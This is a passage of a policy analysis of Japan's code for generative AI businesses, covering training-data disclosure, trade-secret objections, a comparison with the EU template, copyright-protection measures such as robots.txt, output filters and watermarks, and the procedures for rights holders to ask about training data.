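| Public datasets | One dataset of captioned images (name) |
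| Synthetic data | Computer-written captions, to help the model follow prompts |
| Crawlers | K-ImageBot, since 1 April 2024, to collect data for model improvement; one third-party crawler (name), since 1 May 2024 |
| Accountability | The chief AI officer is responsible; K keeps evaluation logs for the period in its internal rules |

From this page, an illustrator can learn that K collected images from the web, and the names of the two crawlers to look for. She can download the public dataset, if it is still available, and search it for her work. She also learns that K licensed some photographs, but not from whom, so she cannot ask the photo library what it charged.

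She still doesn't know whether K used her drawings. The outline doesn't list works or websites. It also gives no quantities, so the "Yes" beside web crawling could mean ten thousand pictures or five billion, and the licensed photographs might be most of the data or a tiny part of it. The secretariat's language-model example mentions several trillion tokens, but the amount of data isn't among the items firms are asked to publish.

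Some rights holders proposed much more disclosure, with developers either giving details of each work where possible or publishing everything about their training data so that nobody would need to ask individual questions. A list of works would be very hard to compile because pictures on the web often have no title or reliable credit, but a list of websites would be much easier, since a crawler needs a page's address to fetch it.

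Under the code, a rights holder has to ask about particular web addresses through Principle 2. This spares developers from publishing a huge list, but it leaves the work to rights holders, who must already suspect a particular firm. Asking firms to publish the rough proportions of data from each type of source would have been a reasonable compromise. If K disclosed that about 80 percent of its images came from crawling and 5 percent from licences, rights holders would understand its business much better, and competitors still couldn't copy its model.

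Firms also lack guidance on some practical points. Businesses asked whether a company with many products could describe only its main services, and said it was hard to judge how much they had to publish to comply. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the December draft did not settle how much detail to disclose, especially where disclosure may conflict with trade secrets. The August text still refers firms to the specimens for the level of detail.

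The drafters expect disclosures to become standardised as more firms publish them. Some respondents wanted a common machine-readable format from the start, which would let outsiders compare firms automatically. Without one, comparison will be slow, because one firm may write "images" where another lists photographs, drawings and film stills. Open-source developers worried instead that the specimens would turn into a checklist that does not suit the many ways they distribute models.

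### The trade-secret objection

Industry groups mainly objected that this half of Principle 1 asked firms to reveal trade secrets. Japanese law protects business information as a trade secret if it is useful, not publicly known and kept secret by its owner. A developer's methods of selecting data and training a model can easily meet that test.

The Japan Internet Providers Association (JAIPA) argued in its comment on the December draft that architecture is central to an AI firm's competitiveness. It said that even an outline of the architecture, the training process or how a system is divided into parts could help rivals imitate it. JAIPA expected Japanese firms to suffer most, because they already compete with much larger overseas companies.

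JAIPA also worried that if providers disclose whose models they use, other developers can treat the disclosures as a list of sales leads, which it described as an everyday problem in business software. It feared that under the code, firms would lose customers if they disclosed this information and look dishonest if they explained why they had not. It asked the government to exclude architecture or allow very abstract descriptions of it, to avoid any disclosure that reveals who uses whose model, and to issue guidance protecting firms that choose to explain instead of disclosing.

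The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade body, accepted transparency about training data as a legitimate goal, but warned in the summary of its comments (CCIA, 2026) that even high-level descriptions of architecture and data sources may expose proprietary systems or business strategy. It also recommended limiting disclosure to high-level, qualitative information, which is hard to reconcile with that warning unless CCIA meant descriptions even more general than the specimens. CCIA argued more persuasively that much of the sensitive information has little to do with copyright. Another respondent made a similar point, that people harmed by unauthorised training gain nothing from knowing a model's architecture.

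The Business Software Alliance objected in January to publishing detailed training methods or very fine-grained data such as lists of web addresses. Principle 1 has never included such lists. The Alliance had better grounds for objecting to a phrase in the December draft's item on the training process, which covered "parameter settings", including the model's inference process and the basis for its decisions. It gave the example of an attacker who learns how a developer tuned an AI malware detector and could then change the malware to avoid detection.

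The drafters deleted that phrase. It was unclear as well as risky, because a large model may have billions of parameters and nobody can tell from a list of them why the model gave a particular answer. Rights holders lost very little, since the deleted details would not have shown whose works the developer used.

The August text also repeats its protection for sensitive information, meaning trade secrets and matters of safety and security, under each of the three principles. Under Principle 1, a firm that cannot disclose part of the outline gives its reason instead. When Yosuke Okada asked on 18 August about disclosures that would make a firm lose its technical lead over competitors, the secretariat said this concern was close to a trade-secret concern.

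The August revision gave firms greater clarity and an explicit mention of security more than new protection. The Cabinet Office's December draft already said that the code did not force firms to disclose information belonging to them, "including but not limited to" trade secrets. Read literally, that was broader than the August version, which protects only sensitive information. The Business Software Alliance still welcomed the revision as an improvement in its August comment, but continued to oppose Principles 2 and 3.

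JAIPA got most of what it wanted, but architecture was not excluded. A one-word answer gives almost no detail, and the sample explanation shows firms how to withhold a licensor's name. The names may still become known, because under Principles 2 and 3 a provider that cannot answer a question is supposed to name the developer of its model.

To meet the concern about reputation, the drafters asked the public to try to keep up an orderly dialogue and to refrain from immediately criticising a firm solely because it has not disclosed some of the items. This request is odd in a code that relies on readers to judge what firms publish. It is also addressed partly to rights holders, who have not agreed to anything. But the words "immediately" and "solely" limit it a good deal. An artist can still criticise a firm that gives a poor reason or withholds nearly everything, and it is fair to expect her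 to read the reason first.

The trade-secret objection is strong against a request for full technical details, such as the exact mixture of data or the method of filtering it, but weak against the specimens, which a firm could complete without telling a competent rival anything useful. Some respondents to the consultation said they could provide many of the items at that level of detail. However, the August text lets the firm decide what counts as a trade secret. K could call the name of its public dataset confidential, and the illustrator could not test that claim.

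### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. Much like the Japanese code, the template divides training data into public datasets, private datasets, crawled data, synthetic data and other sources, but it adds a category for data from users. Its questions about crawlers are also similar, covering their names, purposes and periods of collection. The two documents differ considerably in other respects.

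| Subject | Japanese code, Principle 1 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Developers and providers of generative AI | Developers of general-purpose AI models |
| Architecture and training process | Outline | Not included |
| Amount of data | Not requested | Broad size ranges for each type of data |
| Public datasets | One named in the specimen | Large ones named |
| Crawled websites | No list | List of the most-scraped domains |
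| Retrieval data | Included | Generally not included |
| Accountability arrangements | Outline | Not included |

The biggest difference for rights holders is the list of domains. A domain is the main part of a web address, such as "example.com", and may contain millions of pages. Under the template, a large developer lists the 10 percent of scraped domains from which it took the most content. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

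Such a list would very likely include a big newspaper or an illustration platform, but probably not an illustrator's personal website, because it holds too little content. If she posts her work on a large platform, she can learn that the developer scraped the platform, but not whether it took her pages. The list is still far more informative than the words "carried out", and many rights holders could consult it without writing to the developer.

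Some respondents in Japan called the December draft stricter than the EU's AI Act. It is stricter in scope, because it includes companies that only build services on other people's models, and in what it asks companies to disclose about technical details. Under the AI Act, developers give information about architecture to regulators on request and share some of it with companies that build on their models, whereas the Japanese outline is public. The Business Software Alliance criticised the draft's emphasis on public disclosure. But the AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and it is more demanding than the draft on this subject, which matters most to rights holders.

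Comparisons of this kind led the secretariat to remove the December draft's reference to the AI Act. Some respondents had approved of the reference because they thought consistency with the EU would keep Japan from being at a disadvantage. Others had used the comparison to argue that the draft went too far. Removing the reference made sense because it encouraged readers to compare a voluntary outline with a binding statute. The removal did not affect the items, which are nearly the same as in December.

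In a note added in August, the drafters describe Principle 1 as a measure "for the time being" and say they hope those involved will develop internationally consistent ways of making training data transparent. CCIA had asked Japan to go further and recognise disclosures made under international frameworks. Other respondents suggested accepting documents that firms already publish, such as technical descriptions of their models or reports under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima AI Process.

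The August text has no rule of this kind, but it does not prevent a firm from linking to such documents. A developer that has already published its EU summary could add the link to its Japanese page with little effort. Japanese rights holders would then have a list of domains, which is not among the disclosures in Principle 1.

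## What firms are asked to do to protect intellectual property

The other half of Principle 1 lists nine measures for protecting intellectual property. A firm publishes the status of its response to each measure on the same site as the outline of its models and data.

Here the code asks firms to report their conduct but sets no standard they must meet. A firm that wrote that its crawler ignores robots.txt would disclose its practice as fully as one that obeys every such file. Principle 1 calls for reasons only when a firm cannot disclose an item, so the firm would not have to justify its practice either. Ignoring robots.txt would clearly go against the code's purpose, and few firms would want to admit to it publicly. They are more likely to give a vague, reassuring answer, and the Cabinet Office's registration form repeats that the secretariat does not check a firm's page against the code.

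The table summarises the measures in the August text and the answers that the secretariat wrote as specimens.

| Measure | Specimen answer |
|---|---|
| Adopt an intellectual property policy, make responsibility clear, review both at least yearly and publish a summary | Policy adopted; a department reviews it yearly and publishes the result (links) |
| Do not infringe others' rights when using data, including in training | A process checks development and training (link); the terms of use cover users |
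| Work on using crawlers that follow paywalls and robots.txt; publish this for each crawler and give notice of changes | Obeys paywalls; uses crawlers that follow robots.txt; publishes the policy (link) |
| Keep training logs for a certain period | Keeps logs "during the period of use" |
| Work on avoiding pirate sites | Checks and excludes sites reported by public bodies and others; exchanges information with rights holders' groups |
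| Take technical measures against infringing output, as far as possible | Has an output filter |
| Use watermarks, C2PA or other proof of origin, as far as possible | Supports C2PA; has introduced watermarking |
| Tell users not to use output that seems to infringe | Has a clause in the terms of use |
| Provide a contact point, make its requirements as clear as possible and keep records | Has a copyright contact point (link); keeps records |

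Every specimen describes a firm that does roughly what the measure asks. None suggests what a start-up without a watermark, for example, should write.

### Policies and the promise not to infringe

The measure lets the firm decide what to put in its intellectual property policy. Such a policy is easy to write, and the specimen shows only that the firm has one. A good policy would list the data sources the firm refuses to use and identify who can stop a purchase or a training run.

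In August the Business Software Alliance asked for a review about once every five years instead of every year. Five years is too long for companies that may replace their models several times a year. The change would also save them little work, since the code already generally expects firms to update their whole disclosure annually.

The measure on non-infringement caused more argument. The Alliance feared that the words "including development and training" would lead people to think that lawful training infringes copyright. It asked the government to restate in the code what Article 30-4 permits or, failing that, to delete those words. The final version still has them. The Alliance's fear seems exaggerated, because a request not to infringe doesn't define which acts infringe.

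The measure is weak in a different way because it only asks firms to obey the law. At the hearing on 21 April, the Japan Intellectual Property Association said that infringement is hard to judge and proposed asking firms to take whatever steps they can. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the association also wanted firms to get some credit for explaining that their use falls within Article 30-4. The book, magazine and digital publishers asked for criteria and examples showing what does not infringe, and wanted each firm to disclose its position.

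These two requests complement each other. A firm could explain why it thinks its training is lawful and say whether it ever trains a model further on one artist's work without permission. Rights holders could then dispute a definite legal position, which they can't do when the firm mentions only an unnamed "process", as in the specimen.

The specimen also contains what looks like a typing error. The measure protects the rights of "others" (他者), but the specimen describes checks for infringement of the rights of "other companies" (他社). Both words are pronounced *tasha*. A firm that copied the specimen would not be promising to check for infringement of an individual illustrator's rights.

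### Crawlers, robots.txt and paywalls

A photographer who wants to keep K's crawler out of her gallery needs two lines in her robots.txt file. One names the crawler, K-ImageBot, and the other names the folder it should not visit. A crawler built to comply reads this file before collecting anything else, looks for its name and skips the folder.

A crawler identifies itself to each server it visits by a name called its user agent. The crawler's owner chooses this name and can make the crawler look like an ordinary web browser, so the photographer's logs cannot prove that K stayed away.

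Under the code, a firm publishes its practice for each user agent and gives notice when that practice changes. This would help if K started a crawler under a new name, because the photographer's two lines would not apply to it. The specimen mentions neither the separate user agents nor the notices. One respondent to the consultation also wanted a history of each firm's crawling policy, which would show what K's rules were when it visited a site.

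The code does not explain how K could notify the owners of millions of websites. The EU's code of practice for AI models has a similar commitment and suggests a web feed that rights holders can subscribe to. K could offer one at very little cost.

A paywall gives stronger protection if the server withholds the article until the reader logs in. Some news sites instead send the whole article to the reader's browser and cover it with a subscription notice. A crawler that saves the page's code may then collect the full text without a password.

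In English translation, the December draft looks much stricter on this measure than the final code. The Cabinet Office's translation of the draft tells firms to respect paywalls and use crawlers that follow robots.txt. The translation of the final code asks them to implement "measures such as access restrictions via paywalls", which reads as if AI companies should put up their own paywalls.

The Japanese wording changed much less. The December text already asked firms only to "work on" these things. It mentioned respect for access restrictions separately from the choice of crawler. The August text drops the word "respect" and makes paywalls one of the things a crawler should follow. The older wording applied more clearly to a firm that buys articles from someone who bypassed a paywall. The secretariat told the panel it had revised the measures slightly but did not explain this change.

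The newspaper publishers' association told the panel in April that its members block crawlers through robots.txt, with limited success. It gave no figures, but said that some AI companies ignore the file, do not disclose their user agents, or get members' articles through other companies.

Taein Kim and colleagues (2025) measured crawlers' compliance with robots.txt in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*. They studied their university's web logs over 40 days and changed the file's instructions in controlled experiments. The logs included 130 crawlers that identified themselves and many anonymous ones. Crawlers were less likely to comply when the instructions were stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

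The study covers one institution's websites, so its results may not hold for a Japanese newspaper or an artist's gallery. But it is a good reason to ask for compliance crawler by crawler, since a company may run one crawler that obeys robots.txt and another that never reads it. The finding about AI search matters especially to newspapers. Some companies treat pages they fetch to answer a user's question differently from pages they collect for training, and the measure leaves unclear whether both count as crawling.

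At the April hearing, Tamura pointed out that some crawlers collect pages for both search engines and AI training, with a single control for both uses. Even if such a crawler complies with a publisher's instructions, the publisher can't block AI training without also blocking search, which may lose it visitors. Tamura thought the code could address this problem explicitly, but the drafters added nothing about it.

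Tamura also worried that "machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt" was too open-ended, because every website could invent its own format, and suggested limiting it to standardised methods. The phrase is still in the August text. A limit would have been reasonable if it allowed for new standards. The Business Software Alliance told the panel that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, was discussing a clearer way for owners to signal that they do not want AI developers to train on their data. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises an earlier expert meeting, in September 2024, on the problems with robots.txt and with labels embedded in files.

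A robots.txt file covers only the site it is on, so it does not protect copies on other sites. Illustrators who post on a large platform usually cannot edit that platform's robots.txt file. A label embedded in a picture can stay with it when it is copied, but the label is lost if someone saves a copy without it.

Yosuke Okada objected to the robots.txt measure on 18 August. He said that it came from the EU's AI Act, which the code no longer followed, and that he expected it to cause concern. The minutes record no reply from the secretariat.

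The objection is partly right. EU law lets rights holders refuse commercial data mining, so a machine-readable refusal matters legally there. Japan has no such opt-out, so following the measure can mean leaving alone material that a firm could lawfully copy. But website operators and crawler owners have used robots.txt since 1994, long before the AI Act. The code no longer refers to the act, but that is no reason to drop a useful practice too. A voluntary code would also have little point if it covered only what the law already requires.

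### Pirate sites

Pirate sites rarely have a robots.txt file, so a crawler that obeys every such file can still collect pirated manga. To avoid this, a developer can keep a list of pirate domains and have its crawler check each address against the list before visiting. The developer can also use the list to remove those sites' pages from datasets it buys or downloads.

In the secretariat's example, the firm relies heavily on official information. It waits for a public body or another source to report a pirate site, then checks the report and takes steps such as excluding the site. It also exchanges information with rights holders' groups. The Japan Intellectual Property Association wanted public bodies to take the lead by compiling information on these sites and sending it to AI businesses.

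Japan's code neither includes nor promises a list of infringing websites. The EU's code of practice asks developers to exclude websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers, and provides for a public page with links to official lists. A similar page in Japan would help small firms most, since they cannot easily investigate thousands of foreign websites.

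A list of pirate sites would still miss some pirated copies. Their operators can move to a new domain within days, and the crawler may reach it before anyone reports it. Users also post pirated pages on ordinary social media, which a developer cannot exclude without losing much lawful material.

In the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation, some respondents said that "work on avoiding" leaves it unclear whether a firm actually avoided pirate sites. They wanted firms to disclose whether they had crawled any. This would be a better question, although an honest firm might have to answer that it had found and removed some pirated material and could not rule out more. Another respondent wanted firms to publish their criteria for listing pirate sites and a way to correct mistakes, because a lawful fan site or archive could end up on the list.

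### Training logs

The code asks firms to keep training logs "for a certain period" but does not define "log". A crawl log records which addresses a crawler visited and when. A list of a dataset's contents shows which of those pages the developer kept. A training run's log may contain only the version of the dataset, the settings and the model's error at each step.

The first two records are far more useful to a rights holder, but the wording of the measure best fits a log of the training run. If K keeps only that log, it can truthfully say that it keeps training logs and still be unable to tell whether the photographer's gallery was in the data.

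A footnote refers to the government's AI guidelines for business, which recommend keeping logs of a system's development and learning process, its inputs and outputs during use, and the basis for its decisions. The guidelines limit this to what is reasonable given the amount and content of the data. They advise firms to choose the method, frequency and length of storage based on what would help in investigating accidents, preventing them from happening again and proving liability.

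The specimen provides for keeping logs "during the period of use", presumably while the model is in service. That period is too short for copyright disputes. Under Japan's Civil Code, a victim generally has three years to claim damages after learning of the harm and who caused it, with an outer limit of twenty years from the act. If K withdrew a model after eighteen months and deleted its logs, it could destroy the evidence before an illustrator noticed a suspicious picture.

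Some respondents to the consultation wanted to delete the measure, and others wanted permanent storage. One proposed a period that depends on the system's use, its impact and the need for evidence, and another wanted logs that reveal tampering. Permanent storage of everything would be excessive, especially for users' prompts, which may contain private information. A list of web addresses and collection dates takes much less space than the pages, so a developer could reasonably keep that list for several years after it withdraws a model.

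### Filters on output

Firms can use technical measures against infringing output both before and after the model runs. A filter can reject a request that contains a character's name, or a program can rewrite the request before it reaches the model. Another filter can convert the finished picture into a list of numbers that describes its visual features, compare them with the numbers for protected works, and withhold the picture if they are too close. For text and code, a program can search the output for long passages that match known works.

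Filters on names are easy to evade. CODA, the anti-piracy body, told the panel that when it tested earlier image generators, typing the name "Doraemon" did not produce the manga's robot cat, but other prompts produced it repeatedly. CODA said the results varied greatly over time. It did not say how many attempts it made, so its tests don't indicate how often people get around such filters.

Comparing pictures is harder to evade but requires a collection of works to compare with. A developer is likely to include pictures of Doraemon, but not the drawings of an illustrator with two thousand followers unless she can submit them. The developer must also decide how similar a picture has to be before it is blocked. A strict setting blocks innocent pictures that share a pose or a common design, while a loose one lets close copies through.

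No setting can determine whether an output infringes, because that also depends on whether the output derives from the earlier work and whether the user has permission. In April, the panel's chair, Toshiya Watanabe, suggested that if AI companies had to deal with infringement only through output, they might need such tight controls that their systems would produce less.

The first draft, which the secretariat presented on 12 December 2025, asked for technical measures. By the time the consultation opened two weeks later, the secretariat had added the words "as far as possible". One respondent asked the secretariat to remove that phrase and have firms publish what they do. The publishers wanted advanced filters that check for similarity to existing works and famous characters.

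"As far as possible" is a fair limit, since no filter catches everything. The respondent's request for details was the better part of the proposal. A reader of the specimen learns only that a filter exists, and K could use the same sentence whether it blocks fifty names or compares each picture with millions of works. K could usefully disclose whether it checks prompts, pictures or both, and how artists can add their work to the comparison.

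The Business Software Alliance, which opposes Principles 2 and 3, favours this kind of measure. It told the panel that many models already have output filters, hidden instructions and contract terms to reduce the risk of similar content. These measures reduce harm, but an illustrator can't tell from a filter that blocks copies of her drawing whether the developer trained on it.

### Watermarks and C2PA

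A digital watermark is a pattern that a system hides in its output. In a picture, it may consist of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but a program can detect. In text, the system can slightly favour certain words, so that a long enough passage has a recognisable statistical pattern.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a technical standard for recording where a file came from. A program that supports the standard attaches a record of how the file was made and edited. It also computes a short code from the file's contents and adds a digital signature. If someone later changes the contents without updating the record, the code no longer matches, and a checking program reports the mismatch.

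A picture can easily lose its record when a user saves it in a program that does not support C2PA, takes a screenshot of it, or uploads it to a site that strips such data. A missing record therefore does not prove that a person made the picture.

Watermarks survive copying better because they are part of the picture, but a determined person can often remove them. In *UnMarker*, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner (2025) demonstrated an attack that requires neither the detection program nor knowledge of how the watermark works. The attack disturbs an image's frequencies (its patterns of coarse and fine variation), where a robust watermark has to be. It worked even on watermarks that alter the structure of the picture itself, reducing the best detection rate to 43 percent.

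These results concern someone who tries to erase a watermark. Most people who post a generated picture probably do not try, so a watermark can still identify many pictures. But it is poor protection against someone who sells imitations of an artist's work and wants to hide their origin.

Yosuke Okada told the panel that watermarking and similar technologies were not yet technically settled. Some respondents had said that watermarks and C2PA were still developing, not widely used and easy to remove, and had asked the government to delete the measure. The Business Software Alliance supported the aim but said that no international standard for this information was widely used yet. It proposed changing "as far as possible" to "to the extent reasonably practicable".

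Okada was right about the technology, but this is a weak reason to remove the measure, since firms are only asked to report what they do. A firm that finds watermarks unreliable can say so and describe what it uses instead. The Alliance's wording would make clearer that firms may consider cost, and the drafters could have accepted it with little loss to rights holders.

Watermarks and C2PA also protect intellectual property less than their place on the list suggests. They can help an illustrator show that a picture came from K-Image and identify which company to contact, but they do not show whose drawings K used for training. Even a perfect record of a picture's origin does not stop the picture from infringing.

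The developer of an open model can add a filter and a watermark to its own website, but people who download the model may be able to run it without either. The developer should make clear which protections apply only to its own service. Open-source developers feared that requests for logs and watermarks would spread from service providers to people who publish the underlying models.

### Notices to users

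The code asks firms to tell users not to use output that they think infringes someone's rights. The secretariat's example is a clause in the terms of use "to prevent infringement". Few people read such terms, and a general ban on infringement is less helpful than the advice the code asks for. A short notice beside the download button would reach more users.

Even a clear notice depends on the user recognising the copied work. Someone who asks for a robot cat and gets Doraemon will probably know the character, but someone who gets a close copy of a little-known illustration will not. A notice would work better if it linked to an image search so that users could look for similar pictures before publishing.

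The Business Software Alliance urged the government to put more effort into educating users, since they write the prompts and decide what to do with the results. One respondent argued instead that firms should assume some users will break the rules and build systems that prevent it. A notice may stop a careful user from publishing an accidental copy, but only a technical barrier has much effect on someone who wants a copy.

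### Contact points for rights holders

The last measure is to provide a contact point that can give rights holders timely and appropriate relief. A firm may use an existing office, such as its legal department or customer service desk. It should make the requirements for a complaint as clear as possible and keep records of its responses.

In practice, K would need to tell an illustrator what to send, such as a link to her drawing, the generated picture and proof that she owns the rights. K could then block certain prompts, add her drawing to its filter, or exclude her website from later collection. The specimen provides only a link to the contact point and a promise to keep records, with no deadline for a reply or list of possible remedies.

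One respondent warned that the firms that struggle most to set up a contact point tend to neglect it, and asked the Cabinet Office for a common template with standard questions and reply formats. The template would also help individual artists, who could prepare their evidence once and send it to several companies.

Removing a work from a model trained on it is much harder than blocking an output. The developer can delete the work from its dataset and retrain the model, which may be very expensive. It can also try "unlearning", which means adjusting the existing model to reduce the influence of particular examples, but it is difficult to confirm that nothing remains. One respondent wanted the code to include a request that firms try to remove works from their models when a rights holder complains. The drafters did not add it, so an illustrator who complains to K can at most expect it to consider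 her complaint, and K decides what relief is appropriate.

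## Answering questions about whether a website was used in training

Principles 2 and 3 let rights holders and users ask a firm whether its model's training data include a particular web address, but not whether they include a particular drawing or song. This limits what any answer can prove.

### Why a rights holder needs the answer

Copyright infringement in Japan requires both similarity and reliance (also translated as "dependence"). Someone who arrives at the same result independently does not infringe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a claim over the song "One Rainy Night in Tokyo" because its composer had not known the older song it resembled.

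When a human artist denies copying, the claimant usually relies on circumstantial evidence, such as a clear chance for the artist to have seen the work or an odd mistake that appears in both pictures. It is harder to argue that there was a chance to see the work when the picture was generated, because the person who typed the prompt may never have heard of the illustrator.

In the view of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, set out in its General Understanding, a user who knew the earlier work relied on it. If the user did not know the work but the training data included it, a court will normally infer reliance, although the developer's safeguards against reproducing training examples may defeat the inference. If the user did not know the work and the data did not include it, the resemblance is a coincidence and there is no infringement. A case against a user who did not know the work can therefore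 depend on what the developer trained on.

CODA told the panel that rights holders find it extremely difficult to prove training use or reliance, even when an output closely resembles an existing work. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the hearing on 23 April, the book, magazine and digital publishers wanted reliance to be easier to infer. They asked the government to keep Principles 2 and 3 because the answers would help establish infringement.

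JEITA argued at the same hearing that the General Understanding already supports inferring reliance from a very close resemblance, and questioned the need for a separate procedure. That inference works for near-exact copies, but it helps much less when a picture reproduces a character's face and costume with a different pose and background. Such a picture may be similar enough to infringe but not so similar that coincidence is implausible, and then the training data matter a great deal.

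### Who may ask under Principle 2

Principle 2 covers films, music, drama, literature, photographs, manga, animation, computer games and other material made of text, images, sound or movement, along with programs that deliver such material by computer. The drafters added this list in August to make clear that the principle concerns intellectual property. Tamura wondered why the draft defined "program" but not "animation" or "computer game". He pointed out that a program with a bug might fall outside the definition but still infringe someone's rights. The Cabinet Office's English version of the final code does not define "program".

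The person asking must be taking legal action, or preparing to, over their own rights or legally protected interests. A lawsuit, court conciliation and out-of-court dispute resolution all count. The person's lawyer, or any other agent the law allows to act in court, can ask for them. An industry association that owns no works cannot ask in its own name on behalf of its members.

The record industry had asked the drafters to mention likeness and publicity rights, and interests protected by the Civil Code and unfair competition law. The August text mentions none of these, but the phrase "legally protected interests" is broad enough to include them. The industry also wanted people to be able to submit questions for other legitimate reasons, such as complying with the law. The drafters kept the requirement that questions be linked to legal proceedings, so a publisher that is only deciding whether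 to offer a developer a licence cannot use Principle 2.

Suppose an illustrator finds a T-shirt with a picture that looks like one of her drawings, and the seller admits making the picture with K-Image. Her request to K has to meet three conditions.

She must give K sufficient reasons to believe that she is taking legal action or preparing to. The code does not list documents, but a lawyer's letter or a draft complaint should be enough. The English version is garbled here too, because it requires "the requesting generative AI businesses" to provide these reasons.

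She must also state how she will use the answer and promise not to use it for anything else. If she mentions only a lawsuit against the T-shirt seller, she may break her promise by later using the answer against K, so a careful lawyer would name both purposes at the start.

Finally, she must give the web address and explain why she is asking K about it. The resemblance between the T-shirt and the drawing on that page is an obvious reason. She does not have to supply the prompt, which perhaps only the seller knows.

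The commercial broadcasters told the panel that rights holders considering a lawsuit need to know whether a developer used their content. If K took the condition about legal action to cover only people who had already decided to sue, it would exclude those who need the answer to decide. The code does not define "preparing", but collecting evidence is an ordinary part of preparing a case, and K should accept it as preparation.

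### What the firm is asked to check

If the request meets the conditions, K checks whether the data it used for training, validation and similar purposes include the address. Principle 2 covers the same sources of data as Principle 1, except that it does not mention retrieval data. A newspaper therefore cannot be sure of getting an answer about articles that an AI search service looked up but never used in training.

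The code limits the question to information that the firm can easily access and verify. The international record industry federation IFPI wanted the drafters to delete this limit so that rights holders could obtain complete records of the training data. Some limit is reasonable, since a firm should not have to restore ten-year-old backup tapes for every request. But this one favours firms with poor records, because they can easily look up less and so have to answer fewer questions.

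In August the drafters added footnotes to both principles explaining that nobody is expected to ask whether the work itself was among the crawled material. Koji Okumura told the panel that readers might find these footnotes hard to understand. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 18 August, he understood them to mean that a person can ask whether a web address is in the data, but not whether the data contain something that looks like the work. The secretariat confirmed this. Okumura suggested that the footnotes also describe what a person can ask. The English version of the final code seems to reflect his advice, since it excludes only questions "beyond the scope of" the address or other reference information.

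The code is less clear about whether the firm answers for a single page or a whole website. Under the principle, the illustrator can ask whether the data include the address she gives. In the code's typical example, however, a creator gives the address of the page with her work and asks whether the crawler covered that page's domain, or whether data from third parties came from it. The difference is much larger for a platform with a hundred million pictures than for a personal site with thirty pages.

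A provider that cannot answer names the model's developer, so the operator of a photo-editing app built on K-Image would refer the illustrator to K. The code does not cover longer chains of developers. If K had built its model on another developer's open model, the illustrator would have to ask K who made the original.

### Questions from users

Principle 3 works in much the same way but has a different purpose. A bakery that generates a mascot and then finds a similar one on a designer's website can ask whether that website was used in training. The main differences in the Cabinet Office's August text are as follows.

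| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Someone in or preparing legal proceedings over their own rights, or their lawyer | Someone who generated content with the firm's system |
| What they show | Reasons to believe that they are taking or preparing legal action | The output and the prompt |
| Typical web address | A page with the person's own work | A page with content like the output |
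| Promise | To use the answer only for the stated purpose | The same, and not to use it to start a lawsuit, conciliation or out-of-court dispute resolution |
| If the firm is itself the opponent | It may consider its legal strategy | No such remark |

When Okumura asked about the last difference, the secretariat agreed with his explanation that Principle 3 is for users who have concerns about their own output and have also promised not to litigate. The English version of the final code repeats the remark about legal strategy under Principle 3. This may be a copying error, since the English rules for Principle 3 also mistakenly refer to Principle 2 elsewhere.

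Businesses doubted that anyone would use Principle 3. The AI start-up ABEJA, which presented a joint opinion by eleven start-ups at the April hearing, argued that users who notice that a picture resembles an earlier work will not use it. A respondent to the consultation thought that only a few users would publish the picture anyway, believing that the system had not relied on the earlier work.

This is convincing for an unpublished picture, because generating another takes seconds, but less so for a mascot that the bakery has already printed on ten thousand boxes. If the designer complains, the bakery needs to know whether the resemblance is a coincidence before deciding whether to destroy the boxes, pay the designer or contest the claim.

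JEITA also questioned why the business should pay for the check when the user benefits from the output. But the user cannot do the check because they have no access to the training data, and the business can charge a fee for it.

One respondent to the consultation criticised the promise not to litigate, asking whether users would have to stay silent in court if an answer revealed that a developer had trained on pirated or leaked material. The Japanese wording is narrower than this suggests, because it concerns using the answer to start proceedings. Someone who has already been sued could arguably use the answer in their defence if they had given that as their purpose for asking. The English version seems to exclude any use in litigation.

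Rights holders can also easily work around the promise. The illustrator could generate a similar fox with K-Image herself, ask K about her website as a user, and learn that the answer is yes. She could not use that answer to sue, but the code does not prevent her from then preparing a case and asking the same question under Principle 2.

### Fees, limits and response times

Under both principles, a firm may take steps against abusive requests, such as charging a fee or limiting the number of requests in a given period. The fee or limit should not discourage people from asking or make it difficult to ask. The code sets no figures for either. IFPI wanted the drafters to ban fees and limits, while a respondent to the consultation wanted the government to lead work on standard figures for the industry.

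A modest fee for each letter would be fair, because a person has to read the letter and check the conditions. A fee for each address would be harder to justify, since a computer can look up ten addresses almost as easily as one. Quotas would hurt large publishers most. A publisher with five hundred manga series, each on dozens of pirate sites, could use up a yearly quota on a single series.

The code has no deadline either. Firms should try to answer promptly within a reasonable period and, under Principle 2, avoid hindering rights holders from exercising their rights. An answer that arrives after the time limit for suing has expired would clearly hinder them. Firms should also make their answers as detailed and easy to understand as they can, so a "no" that doesn't mention the records searched would fall short.

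A firm can withhold trade secrets and security information, but the drafters expect it to consider the request sincerely and discuss it with the person who made it before refusing. The Recording Industry Association of Japan feared that firms would decide in a "black box" what counts as a trade secret. An answer about one address reveals very little about how a developer selects data, but thousands of answers together could reveal most of its sources, which is a good reason to limit how people may use the answers.

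The code encourages each firm to publish a policy for handling requests. The firm can consider technical problems, cost, the purpose of the request and, under Principle 2, the kind of proceedings. Masayuki Watanabe lists a process for answering these questions among the code's main demands on businesses. A good policy would state how far back the firm's records go, which models they cover, and whether the firm answers questions about individual pages or only about whole domains. The illustrator could then tell in advance whether a request is worth her time.

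### The records a firm needs

After a crawl, K discards unwanted material, pairs the remaining pictures with captions, and packs everything into large files for training. To answer a question about a web address a year later, K must be able to trace that address through each step.

The crawl log is the most basic record. K also needs a list of sources for datasets it did not collect itself. Finally, it needs an index of the pictures it kept, linking each one to its original address and each set of training files to a model version. Without the index, K can tell the illustrator that its crawler visited her site, but not whether K-Image 2.1 was trained on pictures from it.

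The search is simple if these records exist. K first converts the address to a standard form, so that "http" and "https" versions of the same page match, and then searches the log, the source lists and the index.

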